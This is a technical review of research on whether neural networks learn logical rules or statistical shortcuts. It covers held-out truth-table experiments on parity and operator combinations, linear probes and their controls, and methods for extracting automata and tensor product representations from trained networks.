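When a rule combines many statements, there are too many possible inputs to use them all, so an experimenter has to sample them. The sampling method can itself reveal answers. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed this with BERT, an early transformer language model.

Each problem in Zhang and colleagues' set lists facts ("Alice is happy"), rules ("If Alice is happy and careful, she is sad") and a query, and the task is to decide whether the query follows. The adjectives carry no meaning, and a problem needs at most six steps of inference. Zhang and colleagues first set BERT's weights by hand so that the first layer parsed the text and each later layer carried out one step. This network solved every problem in the set, which shows that BERT can implement the rule.

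They then drew training problems in two ways. The "rule-first" method picks facts and rules at random and works out which statements follow. The "label-first" method labels each statement true or false at random, then picks facts and rules to match. Both can produce any problem in the set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by number of inference steps.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps |
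|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 54.2 | 69.2 |

The correct answers do not depend on how anyone chose the problems, so a network that computed them by inference should do equally well in both tests. In the last row, accuracy drops to 66.9% on problems that need a single step. This is harder to reconcile with learned inference than the weak six-step result in the second row, which could come from losing track in long chains. After training on both samples together, the network did well on new problems from the mixture, but its accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the label-first method.

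They attribute the failure to statistical features, which are properties of a problem that correlate with its answer. One such feature is the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so queries in problems with many rules are more often true. In the rule-first sample, most queries were true in problems with more than 40 rules. A network can therefore do better than chance by counting rules without applying any of them.

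Such features come from the logic itself, and Zhang and colleagues argue that removing all of them from a training set is infeasible. The drop in accuracy shows that the network was not computing the rule, but not which features it used. The number of rules is only one candidate.

### Unseen uses of NOT

Experimenters can avoid this problem by leaving a specific combination of operators out of the training data, so that they know exactly what is new. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained networks to output variable values that make a given logical formula true. For "not $a$, and ($b$ or $c$)", a correct output is $a=0$, $b=1$. The formulas used up to five variables and the operators NOT, AND, OR, XOR and IFF ("both sides have the same truth value").

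When the training set contained every combination, a standard transformer got 94% of new formulas right. It scored about the same on the training formulas, so it had not just memorised them. Langedijk and colleagues also tested a transformer whose position information followed the formula's tree structure, an LSTM, and a graph network in which each symbol exchanges information only with its neighbours in the tree. All three scored at least 87%.

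The researchers then made seven more training sets, each without one combination. Where they could, they rewrote formulas instead of deleting them. In the set without NOT applied to OR, "not ($a$ or $b$)" became "not $a$, and not $b$", which is true in exactly the same cases. The networks therefore still saw formulas with that meaning, but never in that form.

In four of the seven cases, the transformers lost little or no accuracy on the missing combination. They could negate the variable $b$ even though they had seen NOT applied only to other variables, and they could handle AND applied to XOR. But they failed when the missing combination was NOT applied to AND, OR or XOR. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on short formulas built to contain these combinations. Random guessing would score about 26% across the test set.

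| Missing combination | Transformer | Transformer with tree positions | Graph network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT applied to XOR | 25 | 59 | 61 | 78 |
| NOT applied to AND | 35 | 69 | 75 | 70 |
| NOT applied to OR | 18 | 15 | 26 | 25 |

When the standard transformer gave wrong answers, it often behaved as if the NOT were absent. For "not ($e$ and $b$)", it set both variables to 1, which is the only assignment that makes the formula false and the correct answer for "$e$ and $b$". To measure how often this happened, Langedijk and colleagues removed the NOT from each formula and ran the network again. In 64% of the XOR cases, 52% of the AND cases and 49% of the OR cases, the network gave the same output for both formulas, and that output was wrong for the original but right for the version without NOT.

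An unfamiliar pair of neighbouring symbols cannot fully explain the difficulty of negating an operator. The networks read operators before their arguments, so leaving out negated $b$ also removes a pair of symbols from training, and the transformers coped with that. The task itself may be harder because a solution for $A$ never satisfies "not $A$", whereas a network can often satisfy "$A$ and $B$" by combining solutions for $A$ and $B$.

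These networks learned to apply NOT to variables and some operators, but this did not generalise to all operators. The tree-based networks and the LSTM did better, which shows that the architecture matters, although none of the four could reliably negate OR. Langedijk and colleagues trained as few as two copies of some networks, so small differences between columns mean little.

### Parity with one row missing

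Leaving out one row of a truth table gives an even sharper test, because we can prove what similarity would predict. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) used the parity of three bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

Suppose the missing row is 111, whose parity is 1. The other seven rows lie at these distances from it, counting the bits that differ:

| Distance from 111 | Rows | Parity |
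|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110, 101, 011 | 0 |
| 2 | 100, 010, 001 | 1 |
| 3 | 000 | 0 |

All three of the closest rows have the wrong answer. Suppose instead that every row votes, with weight $w_1$ at distance 1, $w_2$ at distance 2 and $w_3$ at distance 3, and that closer rows count at least as much as farther ones. The answer 1 gets $3w_2$ votes and the answer 0 gets $3w_1+w_3$. Since $w_1 \ge w_2$, the correct answer, 1, can never win. It can only tie, when $w_1=w_2$ and $w_3=0$. The same is true for every other missing row, because flipping one bit always flips the parity.

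For parity of $n$ bits, Gray proves a similar result for weights that shrink by a constant factor $r$ with each extra bit of distance, where $0<r\le 1$. There are $\binom{n}{d}$ rows at distance $d$, and they have the correct answer only when $d$ is even. The votes for the correct answer minus the votes against it are therefore

$$\sum_{d=1}^{n}\binom{n}{d}(-1)^d r^d=(1-r)^n-1,$$

which is always negative. The proof extends to mixtures of such weights, and to several standard statistical methods based on similarity. It does not cover every similarity vote on longer inputs. With four bits, the ten closest rows are four at distance 1, which are wrong, and six at distance 2, which are right, so an equal vote among those ten gives the correct answer.

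Decision trees fail for a related reason. A tree groups rows that share the same values for some of the bits. In the full table, any such group with at least one free bit has equally many outputs of 0 and 1. Removing the missing row therefore leaves its group with a majority of the opposite output, which the tree predicts.

The theory predicts that many networks will learn the lowest-degree fit, which also gets a missing parity row wrong. So a network that gets this row right is using neither that fit nor any kind of similarity that the proofs cover.

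### The automaton experiment

Gray embedded the truth table in a cellular automaton, a set of cells that all update together in steps according to one local rule. The automaton had 101 cells in a ring, and each cell's next value was the parity of its own value and those of its two neighbours. A two-layer transformer learned to predict four steps from a random starting state. Wherever the chosen pattern occurred, at any step, Gray left that cell's next value out of the error calculation, so the network never received a direct correction for the missing row of the truth table.

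He repeated this for each of the eight possible missing rows, with ten training runs per row, and counted a run as a success if the network was right on at least 70% of the hidden cases. After 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 runs had succeeded. He then trained for 220 passes on the six rows where every run had failed, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Reading his pattern numbers as binary gives this breakdown:

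| Missing row | Correct output | Successes after 50 passes | Successes after 220 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 010 | 1 | 4 of 10 | not rerun |
| 011 | 0 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 101 | 0 | 4 of 10 | not rerun |
| 110 | 0 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Even with the longer training, most runs failed on 000 and 111. Describing the change as a rise from 10% to 78% is misleading because the two totals cover different sets of rows.

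During training, accuracy on the missing row stayed near 0%, well below the 50% expected from coin flips, until the network was right on about 85% of the visible cases. Accuracy on the missing row then rose sharply. Both similarity and the lowest-degree fit predict the consistent early errors, which the network later corrected in the successful runs.

Gray also tested other rules. For two three-cell rules that mix XOR with other operations, 41 and 55 of 80 runs succeeded after 50 passes with one row hidden. For two five-cell rules with 8 of the 32 rows hidden, all ten runs succeeded for each rule, with average accuracies of 96.7% and 99.5%. These results are weaker evidence against similarity, because the proof covers only parity. On the rule "left XOR (centre OR right)", for example, a vote of the three closest rows gives the right answer for two of the eight rows.

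### Where the missing answer comes from

A network can recover the missing row because that row's value affects later steps. For example, if three adjacent cells are on and the cells around them are off, the middle cell has the pattern 111, so its next value is hidden. If the network wrongly predicts 0 for that cell and uses the prediction to compute the next step, the error spreads.

| | Correct | With the wrong value for 111 |
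|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| Step 1 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 |
| Step 2 | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 |

At step 2, the three middle cells are all wrong. Their patterns in the correct row at step 1 are 101, 010 and 101, which are all visible, so the training procedure penalises all three errors. A network that answers the other seven patterns correctly can remove these errors only by changing its answer for 111.

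Gray checked this with a program that solves for the hidden values directly. It could never determine them from one step but always could from two, which gave about 31 equations for the 12 or 13 hidden cells in a typical row. The training data therefore determine the missing row completely, though indirectly. This is why the result is compatible with the lowest-degree theory. That theory applies when several rules fit the training data equally well, but here the lowest-degree fit to the seven visible rows makes errors at the second step.

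Experiments on one of the five-cell rules support this account. When Gray trained the network on single steps only, none of ten runs succeeded, and average accuracy on the hidden rows was 63.1%, close to the 62.5% from always giving the most common hidden answer. With several steps, all ten runs succeeded when the network passed probabilities from each step to the next, which let corrections flow back smoothly through all the steps. Only one in ten succeeded when the network first rounded each prediction to 0 or 1. On "left XOR (centre OR right)", 10 of 60 runs with rounding succeeded on the rows where the three-neighbour vote is wrong, so rounding did not always prevent recovery.

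The paper's title therefore overstates the result. The network learned a row without direct corrections, but it had seen the row's consequences many times. Some of the comparisons with similarity methods are also uneven. Gray gave the starting rows and the visible cells from all four steps to a random forest (a collection of decision trees), which scored below 1% on the hidden cases. But the forest predicted each cell separately and never fed its predictions into a later step, so it could not use the information that helped the transformer.

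A transformer trained in the ordinary way, by gradual correction, can use indirect evidence to override the answer that similarity favours. This result comes from a single-author preprint that tested small networks, and their success varied with the random seed and the row.

### Chains of operators

Gray's second task does not use a cellular automaton. The network receives five whole numbers from 0 to 63, called $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ and $u$, which satisfy

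$$(a \;\mathrm{op}_1\; b)\;\mathrm{op}_2\; c = d.$$

The network has to work out the two operators, then write out the value of $a\;\mathrm{op}_1\;b$ and the result of applying the second operator to that value and $u$. There are seven operators, including AND, OR, XOR and shifting a number's binary digits one place, which makes 49 ordered pairs. The network is trained on 48 pairs and tested on the remaining one. The test pair is therefore a new combination of operators that appeared in training, as in Langedijk and colleagues' experiment.

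Gray left out each of the 49 pairs in turn. The transformer averaged 41.8% on the missing pair, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2%, while the best similarity-based method averaged 4.3%. On pairs it had seen, the transformer scored 88–94%. Having the network write out the intermediate value helped. When Gray trained it to output only the operators' names, accuracy on "XOR, then OR" fell from 73.2% to 29.1%.

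He also changed the inputs to find out what the network relied on. Replacing $c$ and $d$ with numbers that implied a different second operator usually changed the network's answer for that operator but not for the first. Replacing $u$, which carries no information about either operator, changed the answers in at most 3% of cases.

Gray also compared the transformer with a stronger baseline, a program he wrote that estimates each operator's truth table from the same training data and then tries every pair. On the seven missing pairs for which he lists results, the program scored at least 99.2%, while the transformer scored between 11.6% and 73.2%. The training data therefore contained nearly everything needed to solve the task, but the transformer recombined the operators only part of the time.

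### What answers alone leave open

A network can fail a behavioural test and still have some of the rule's structure. *Can Neural Networks Learn Implicit Logic from Physical Reasoning?* (2023) adapts a test for animals and young children. A ball is in place A or place B, and the test measures whether a subject who sees that it is not in A expects it in B. The networks learned to track hidden objects but failed the test, even after training on a task that had the same logic but looked different. However, when networks trained on one task were trained further on another with the same logic, some of what they had learned carried over, so they had acquired some of the shared structure even though they could not use it on the test.

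Passing a test is also ambiguous, because a test rules out only the alternatives that someone thought to include. In the task with two pairs of objects, a network could measure the distance between the objects in each pair and answer "yes" whenever the two distances are close. If both pairs match, both distances are 0. If neither does, both distances are large and usually similar. If only one pair matches, one distance is 0 and the other is large. With a suitable cut-off, this method gives the right answer about 97% of the time for objects made of ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and it is more accurate for objects made of more numbers.

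This shortcut works on entirely new objects without checking whether the two objects in either pair are equal. An experimenter could test for it with one pair of nearly identical objects and one pair of very different ones. The objects differ within each pair, so the rule gives "yes", while the shortcut gives "no". Standard test sets of random objects almost never contain such a case.

With three-bit parity, no further behavioural test is possible, because there are only eight rows and a successful network gets all of them right. Such a network could compute the parity of two bits and combine the result with the third, or it could have one detector for each row, which is how Gray proves that a transformer can represent any rule on three cells. The network with one detector per row would be a lookup table, and training would have filled in its last entry indirectly.

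Gray fitted a formula to the outputs of two successful networks and found large terms that multiply the bits together, as parity requires. But a formula with eight adjustable coefficients can match any outputs on eight rows, so its terms would be much the same for either kind of network. Gray therefore makes a claim only about which function the networks compute, not about the circuit they use to compute it.

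## Reading a rule's variables from a network's activations

Researchers can study how a network computes parity, or any other rule, by looking for the rule's intermediate variables in the network's hidden layers. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a variable from the network's activations.

### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe takes the activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$ of a layer, computes

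$$s=w_1h_1+\cdots+w_nh_n+c,$$

and answers "yes" when $s$ is above zero. Suppose a researcher wants to read "A and B" from the XOR network with hidden neurons $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$.

1. She runs the network on each input and records $h_1$ and $h_2$, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
2. She labels each record 1 if both inputs were on and 0 otherwise.
3. She fits $w_1$, $w_2$ and $c$ to the labels, usually by logistic regression. This method treats $1/(1+e^{-s})$ as the probability of "yes" and adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible.
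4. She scores the probe on inputs that she kept out of its training.

One probe that works is $s=h_1+h_2-2$.

| a | b | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | A and B | $s$ | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

A truth table with four rows leaves none to hold out for testing a probe, so a real experiment needs a task with more inputs. It also needs a baseline, because "A and B" is false on three of the four rows, and a probe that always answers "no" is right 75% of the time. No probe can do better than that on the other XOR network, with neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, because its activations are the same when both inputs are on as when both are off.

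### Why a perfect score can mean little

The first network has a neuron for "both on", but the probe can detect this case from $h_1$ alone, because $h_1-1.5$ is above zero only when both inputs are on. A probe on the raw inputs also works, using the score $a+b-1.5$. If linear probes can read $a$ and $b$ from a layer without error, another linear probe can read "A and B" from it, whether or not the network ever computes AND.

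A more powerful probe, such as one with its own hidden layer, can compute XOR from the raw bits, so its success may show only that the probe learned the rule.

The network may also never use the variable, as with the silent neuron described earlier.

### Controls

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for what the probe itself learns. The researcher gives each word a fixed random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no connection with language, so accuracy on them measures how well the probe can memorise. The relevant result is how much more accurate the probe is on the real variable. The same reasoning applies to truth tables. There are 16 ways to label the four rows of two bits, and a linear probe on the raw bits can reproduce 14 of them, all except XOR and its negation, so reading "A and B" from a network's activations is weak evidence that the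 network computed it.

Another control replaces the trained layers with random ones. If a probe reads the variable equally well from the random layers, training did not put it there. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) recommends this control when the layer and the input differ greatly in size, because probes on the two are then hard to compare.

Researchers also limit the probe's complexity, typically to a linear function or a single neuron. This helps less in wide layers, because a linear probe that reads more activations than it has training examples can usually fit any labels. In that case, high accuracy on the training data is not evidence that the layer encodes the variable.

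Held-out combinations give a more specific test. Suppose three networks compute the parity of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and a researcher probes a hidden layer of each for "$x_1$ XOR $x_2$". The first network computes this variable with the two-neuron XOR gate and passes $x_3$ along. The second has one neuron for each of the eight rows of the truth table. The third only counts the bits that are on, using $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$, where $s$ is now that count.

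| Hidden layer | Probe trained and scored on all rows | Trained with $x_3=0$, scored with $x_3=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| XOR gate | 100% | 100% |
| One neuron per row | 100% | 50% |
| Count of bits | 75% | 25% |

A probe trained on all the rows cannot distinguish the lookup table from the network that computes the variable. Any variable can be read from a layer with one neuron per row, since the probe can add up the neurons for the rows where the variable is true. Holding out the rows where $x_3=1$ separates the two networks. The lookup table's neurons for those rows stay at 0 while the probe trains, so their weights stay at zero and the probe gives all four held-out rows the same answer. In the counting network, a count of 1 means that "$x_1$ XOR $x_2$" is true when $x_3$ is off and false when it is on, so what the probe learns about that count with $x_3$ off is wrong when $x_3$ is on.

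### A definition of a non-trivial internal model

Li and colleagues turn some of these worries into a definition. They split a network into two stages,

$$X \xrightarrow{\;f_1\;} Z \xrightarrow{\;f_2\;} Y,$$

where $X$ holds the inputs, $Z$ the activations of a hidden layer and $Y$ the outputs. The layer contains a model $M$ of some part of the world if a simple function $g$, such as a linear probe, recovers $M$ from $Z$. The relation between the world and $M$ must also be simple, or $M$ could be anything. They then add conditions that rule out trivial cases:

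- The model is learned if no equally simple function recovers $M$ from the inputs $X$.
- It is emergent if no equally simple function recovers $M$ from the outputs $Y$.
- It is causal if $M$ determines some varying aspect of the output, and causally complete if it determines the whole output, so that $f_2=\varphi_2\circ g$ for some function $\varphi_2$.

"A and B" in the XOR network fails the first condition. A better candidate is "the first two objects are equal", from the task where the answer is "yes" if two pairs of objects both match or both differ. No linear function of the raw objects can detect equality. For any two objects $x$ and $y$, the scores such a function gives $(x,x)$ and $(y,y)$ have the same total as those it gives $(x,y)$ and $(y,x)$, so the first two scores cannot both be above zero while the last two are both below. Knowing the final answer also isn't enough to tell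 whether the first pair matches. If a linear probe can decode this variable from a hidden layer, the variable is both learned and emergent.

Li and colleagues illustrate causality with a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. In 2017 its developers found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive. The network wrote positive text when they fixed the neuron at one value and negative text when they fixed it at another. The model was causal but incomplete, because the neuron controlled the sentiment of the text and not its exact characters.

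A lookup table can still meet these conditions. In the parity network with one neuron per row, let $M$ consist of "$x_1$ XOR $x_2$" and $x_3$. A linear function recovers both variables from the hidden layer, no linear function recovers both from the inputs or from the output, and together they determine the answer on every row. Li and colleagues suggest also checking the causal equation on activations that no ordinary input produces, where a lookup table could violate the rule. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) instead requires an internal model to describe its target more compactly than a list of cases would, so a system that only memorises has no internal model.

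### Decodable XORs

XOR should be a stricter test for linear probes than AND. If a layer encodes only $a$ and $b$, each along its own direction, the best linear probe for XOR gets 75% accuracy, for example by computing OR. A higher score means the layer contains something beyond those two directions.

The 2024 post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reports such scores where the network had no evident use for the variable. The language model LLaMA-2-13B processed statements about cities, some containing "not", each preceded by "Alice:" or "Bob:". Linear probes on its activations at the final full stop read "starts with Alice XOR contains not" with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The other pairs of unrelated features tested gave the same result.

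Some of the proposed explanations involve no deliberate computation of XOR. For bits, XOR is

$$a+b-2ab,$$

so a linear probe can read it from any layer that carries a trace of the product $ab$ in a direction of its own. One commenter on the post suggested that interference leaves this trace. If the same parts of the network help to write both features, the activations for $a$ come out slightly different when $b$ is also on. A systematic difference is enough for a probe, even if it is small. Another possibility is that the network computes many other features for good reasons, each weakly correlated with $ab$, and the probe adds them up.

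Other commenters thought the XORs might be useful. A language model's early layers have little information about what later layers will need, so the model may compute many combinations in advance and use only a few. XOR with "contains not" also has a natural use, since "not" reverses whether a statement is true.

To test whether XORs appear in any large network by chance, the model's weights were shuffled and the probes retrained. The probes could still read the two original features, but did no better on their XOR than the 75% accuracy that OR achieves. The XOR's readability therefore depends on the model's training, though this doesn't show that the model uses the XOR.

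Other attempts found weaker effects. One commenter combined "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model and got at most 75% accuracy on the XOR, with over 90% on each feature alone. The commenter called the result preliminary. Another reported that in Pythia-70m, a much smaller language model, a probe beat 75% only at the last layer and at step 16,000 of training. The effect may depend on the model and the features.

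Decodable XORs also affect probes for ordinary variables. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for $a$ on inputs where $b$ is always off. There $a$ and "$a$ XOR $b$" are identical, so the probe uses both. If the XOR direction is $r$ times as strong as the direction for $a$, the best-separating probe computes, apart from a constant,

$$a+r^2\,(a\ \mathrm{XOR}\ b).$$

The gap between "yes" and "no" inputs is $1+r^2$ in training but shrinks to $1-r^2$ when $b$ is on. If $r=1$, the gap vanishes and the probe is useless on the new inputs. If $r=\tfrac12$, the gap falls only from 1.25 to 0.75. The post found that XOR directions in LLaMA-2-13B were weaker than the directions of the original features, which may be why probes often transfer to new kinds of input. A truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, but probes transferred less well from statements without "not"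 to statements with it.

### Reasoning types and task format

A probe can also succeed because the variable always occurs together with something easier to detect. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested this on Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer language model. They took 250 problems from each of three collections, meant to test deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation for some observations) respectively. A linear probe at layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

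Each type of problem came from a single collection, so a probe that identified the type could have been detecting the collection instead. The collections differed in vocabulary and subject, and the abductive problems had two answer options while the others had four. When Sahoo and colleagues left out the abductive problems, the probe still separated the other two types almost perfectly, so the number of options was not the only clue.

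They then used regression to predict each activation from the problem's source, its number of options and the length of the model's response. After they subtracted these predictions from the activations, probe accuracy dropped to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance. They concluded that the separation came entirely from format.

That conclusion is too strong. Because source and type coincide, subtracting the effect of the source gives all three types nearly the same average activation. If the averages of equally common classes are exactly equal, the best-fitting logistic probe gives the activations zero weight. Accuracy would therefore have dropped to chance even if the model had represented the three types of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuine signal along with the format.

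They also added the direction from one type to another to the model's activations. The model then corrected 40.0% of the problems it had previously got wrong, compared with 31.7% for random directions. The difference was not significant, but they tested at most 15 problems, too few to rule out a real effect. The experiment does show that the perfect score is not evidence for separate types of reasoning. Testing whether they exist would require problems of each type in the same format. This is easier with small logical tasks, where an experimenter can keep the vocabulary and length fixed and change only the rule.

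### Rule direction in a network of lookup tables

*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) compares probes on a trained network with probes on its inputs and on random layers. The network solves picture puzzles with a three-by-three grid and one panel missing. In the puzzles used for probing, one attribute (shape, size, shade or rotation) changes along one direction (rows, columns or either diagonal).

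An image-processing stage turns each object into a string of bits. The reasoning stage consists of small lookup tables. Each table reads a few bits and returns a stored value that training adjusts. The first layer of this stage applies the same tables to every pair of objects and compares their corresponding bits. The next layer combines the comparisons.

Eren and colleagues trained linear probes on 1,000 puzzles and tested them on new puzzles, some with shapes the network had never seen. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Guessing would give 25%, since there are four equally common answers.

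| Where the probe reads | Direction, familiar shapes | Direction, new shapes | Attribute, familiar shapes | Attribute, new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object codes | 67.5 | 64.7 | 79.3 | 70.6 |
| Pair comparisons | 80.7 | 72.4 | 79.9 | 69.8 |
| Next layer | 86.4 | 80.3 | 81.4 | 77.2 |
| Pair comparisons, random tables | 75.9 | 70.4 | – | – |
| Next layer, random tables and wiring | 71.4 | 65.8 | – | – |

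For familiar shapes, the attribute can be read almost as well from the object codes as from the later layers. A researcher who probed only the last of these layers could have concluded that the reasoning stage computed a variable that the image-processing stage had already supplied.

Direction becomes easier to read from the activations as the network processes the puzzle, but not all of this improvement comes from training. Comparing pairs using random tables raises accuracy from 67.5% to 75.9%, and training the tables adds another 4.8 points, so most of the first layer's gain comes from the designers' decision to compare matching bits. In the next layer, the trained network beats the random one by 15 points on familiar shapes and 14.5 on new ones, which is much better evidence that training made direction easier to read.

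These scores don't show that the network chooses its answer by working out the direction. It solved 94.4% of the one-rule puzzles with familiar shapes, more than the 86.4% of directions that the probe could read. Later layers may make the direction clearer, or the network may choose some answers without it.

### Testing learned concepts

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) combines probes with a test of whether the network's answer depends on what the probes detect. Pavlick summarised these tests on made-up names in her talk. There are 18 names, one for each combination of three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of stroke. Lovering and Pavlick used five image networks, three of them already trained on other images, and fitted a linear classifier to predict the name from each network's final activations.

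Lovering and Pavlick first tested whether the networks based names on the right visual features. They generated images that differed in only one feature and checked whether the predicted name changed accordingly. The networks were right about 98% of the time. When each name went with a particular colour in 99% of the training images, accuracy fell on images without that link, but the pretrained networks still reached 75%, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

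To test reusability, they used a held-out-combination control, training a probe for one feature on a few names and testing it on others. For example, a layout probe might be trained only on smooth ovals and then used to classify the layout of rectangles. Accuracy was over 99% on familiar combinations and around 75% on new ones, and it rose when training included more combinations. Guessing would give 33% for layout or shape and 50% for stroke.

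The third test concerns modularity, meaning that one can remove a feature without damaging the others. If a probe reads layout along the direction $w$, replacing the activations $z$ by

$$z-\frac{w\cdot z}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

removes all variation along that direction. After Lovering and Pavlick removed a feature by a method of this kind, probes for it mostly fell to about chance, while probes for the other features mostly stayed accurate. The results were less clean when the probes had trained on few combinations.

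The causal test uses the same removal but measures its effect on the predicted name. With layout removed, the classifier should confuse names that differ only in layout and still distinguish the rest. All five networks failed because the predicted names still matched the removed feature far more often than chance. Repeating the removal damaged every feature, not just the intended one.

Lovering and Pavlick infer that the name classifier relies on different information from the probes. A layer may encode layout along several directions, so deleting one disables the probe but leaves others that the classifier can use. The layer may also represent each whole combination separately, in which case the classifier would not need to use the parts. Or the removal may have been inadequate, because it deleted only linear information, and only from the final activations.

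Lovering and Pavlick checked whether the network combines the parts in earlier layers. If it does, an image in which the probe mistakes an oval for a rectangle should also get the rectangle's name. Error rates across all images roughly matched this prediction, but on individual images, the probes and a name classifier trained on the same layer mostly made different mistakes until the final layer. They regard this as inconclusive, because two classifiers guessing between oval and rectangle will often disagree even if they depend on the same uncertain information.

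## Replacing a network's representations with a symbolic formula

A probe recovers one variable from a layer and leaves the rest unexplained. A more demanding test is to write a formula for everything the layer contains, replace the layer with the formula's output, and count how often the network still gives the right answer. An older practice was to replace the entire network with something readable.

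### Extracting rules and automata

In the 1990s, Towell and Shavlik turned trained networks into if-then rules, and Craven and Shavlik turned them into decision trees. For recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, a natural replacement is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. It updates its state after each symbol and accepts or rejects the string based on its final state. An automaton for parity needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far".

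Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extracted automata with a standard learning algorithm, which has the network classify chosen strings and proposes the smallest automaton that fits the results. The algorithm then needs a string that the automaton and the network classify differently. Random search for such a string is slow when the two are similar, so Weiss and colleagues also divided the network's hidden states into regions and treated the regions as a second automaton. When the two automata classified a string differently, the researchers ran the network on it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, they used the string to correct it, and if the division was too coarse, they split a region.

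The method recovered the right automaton in under two seconds for every network trained on one of seven standard test languages. One of these languages combines two parities, as its strings have an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. For networks trained on random languages, the method recovered the exact language within its 30-second limit in 36 of 54 cases.

The method also exposed networks that had learned the wrong rule. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The method found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which have no @ sign, and took less than four seconds to generate each one. Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds.

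Extraction is therefore a strong test of behaviour, but an extracted model that reproduces a network's behaviour may not describe how the network computes it. For example, one network might track only whether the number of 1s is odd, while another counts them in cycles of four. Both compute parity, so the smallest automaton for each has the same two states.

### Tensor product representations

Smolensky's tensor product representations, introduced earlier, supply a formula for the activations themselves. They describe a structure as a set of fillers, which are its elements, each paired with a role, which is its position. A list of two letters is enough to show the arithmetic. Give each letter and each position a vector:

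$$A=(1,2),\quad B=(3,1),\quad \text{first}=(1,0),\quad \text{second}=(1,1).$$

Binding a letter to a position means multiplying every number in the letter's vector by every number in the position's vector. The resulting grid is their tensor product, written with the sign $\otimes$:

$$A\otimes\text{first}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B\otimes\text{second}=\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

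The grid for a whole list is the sum of the grids for its pairs:

$$AB=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad BA=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the letters' vectors without positions would give (4,3) for both lists. Including positions gives the two lists different sums, from which the letters can be recovered. In this example, the second column is the second letter's vector, and the first column minus the second is the first letter's vector. Exact recovery is possible whenever no position vector is a weighted sum of the others.

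A trained network has no reason to lay out its numbers so neatly, so the last step is a linear transformation. Suppose it replaces each row $(p,q)$ by $(p+q,\;p-q)$ and writes the results in one line. Then AB becomes (7,1,4,2) and BA becomes (5,3,5,1). The letters are no longer visible, but a decoder can still recover them by undoing the transformation. In general, the encoding is

$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b,$$

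where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the vectors for each filler and its role, $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ is a constant vector.

This formula is restrictive. If roles are positions counted from the left, replacing the first letter must shift the encoding by the same amount whatever follows, so that

$$E(VMZ)=E(QMZ)-E(QS)+E(VS).$$

Most ways of turning lists into vectors break equations like this one, so the formula can fail to fit.

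### Fitting the formula to networks that handle lists

McCoy and colleagues apply their method, DISCOVER, to networks made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the input into one or more vectors, and the decoder produces the output from those vectors.

1. They choose a role scheme, which is a way of naming the position of each element.
2. They adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to bring the formula's encodings as close as possible to the encoder's.
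3. On new inputs, they give the decoder the formula's encoding instead of the encoder's.
4. They count how often the decoder produces the entire correct output.

The second step uses only the encoder's vectors, so the fit gets no credit for making the decoder answer correctly.

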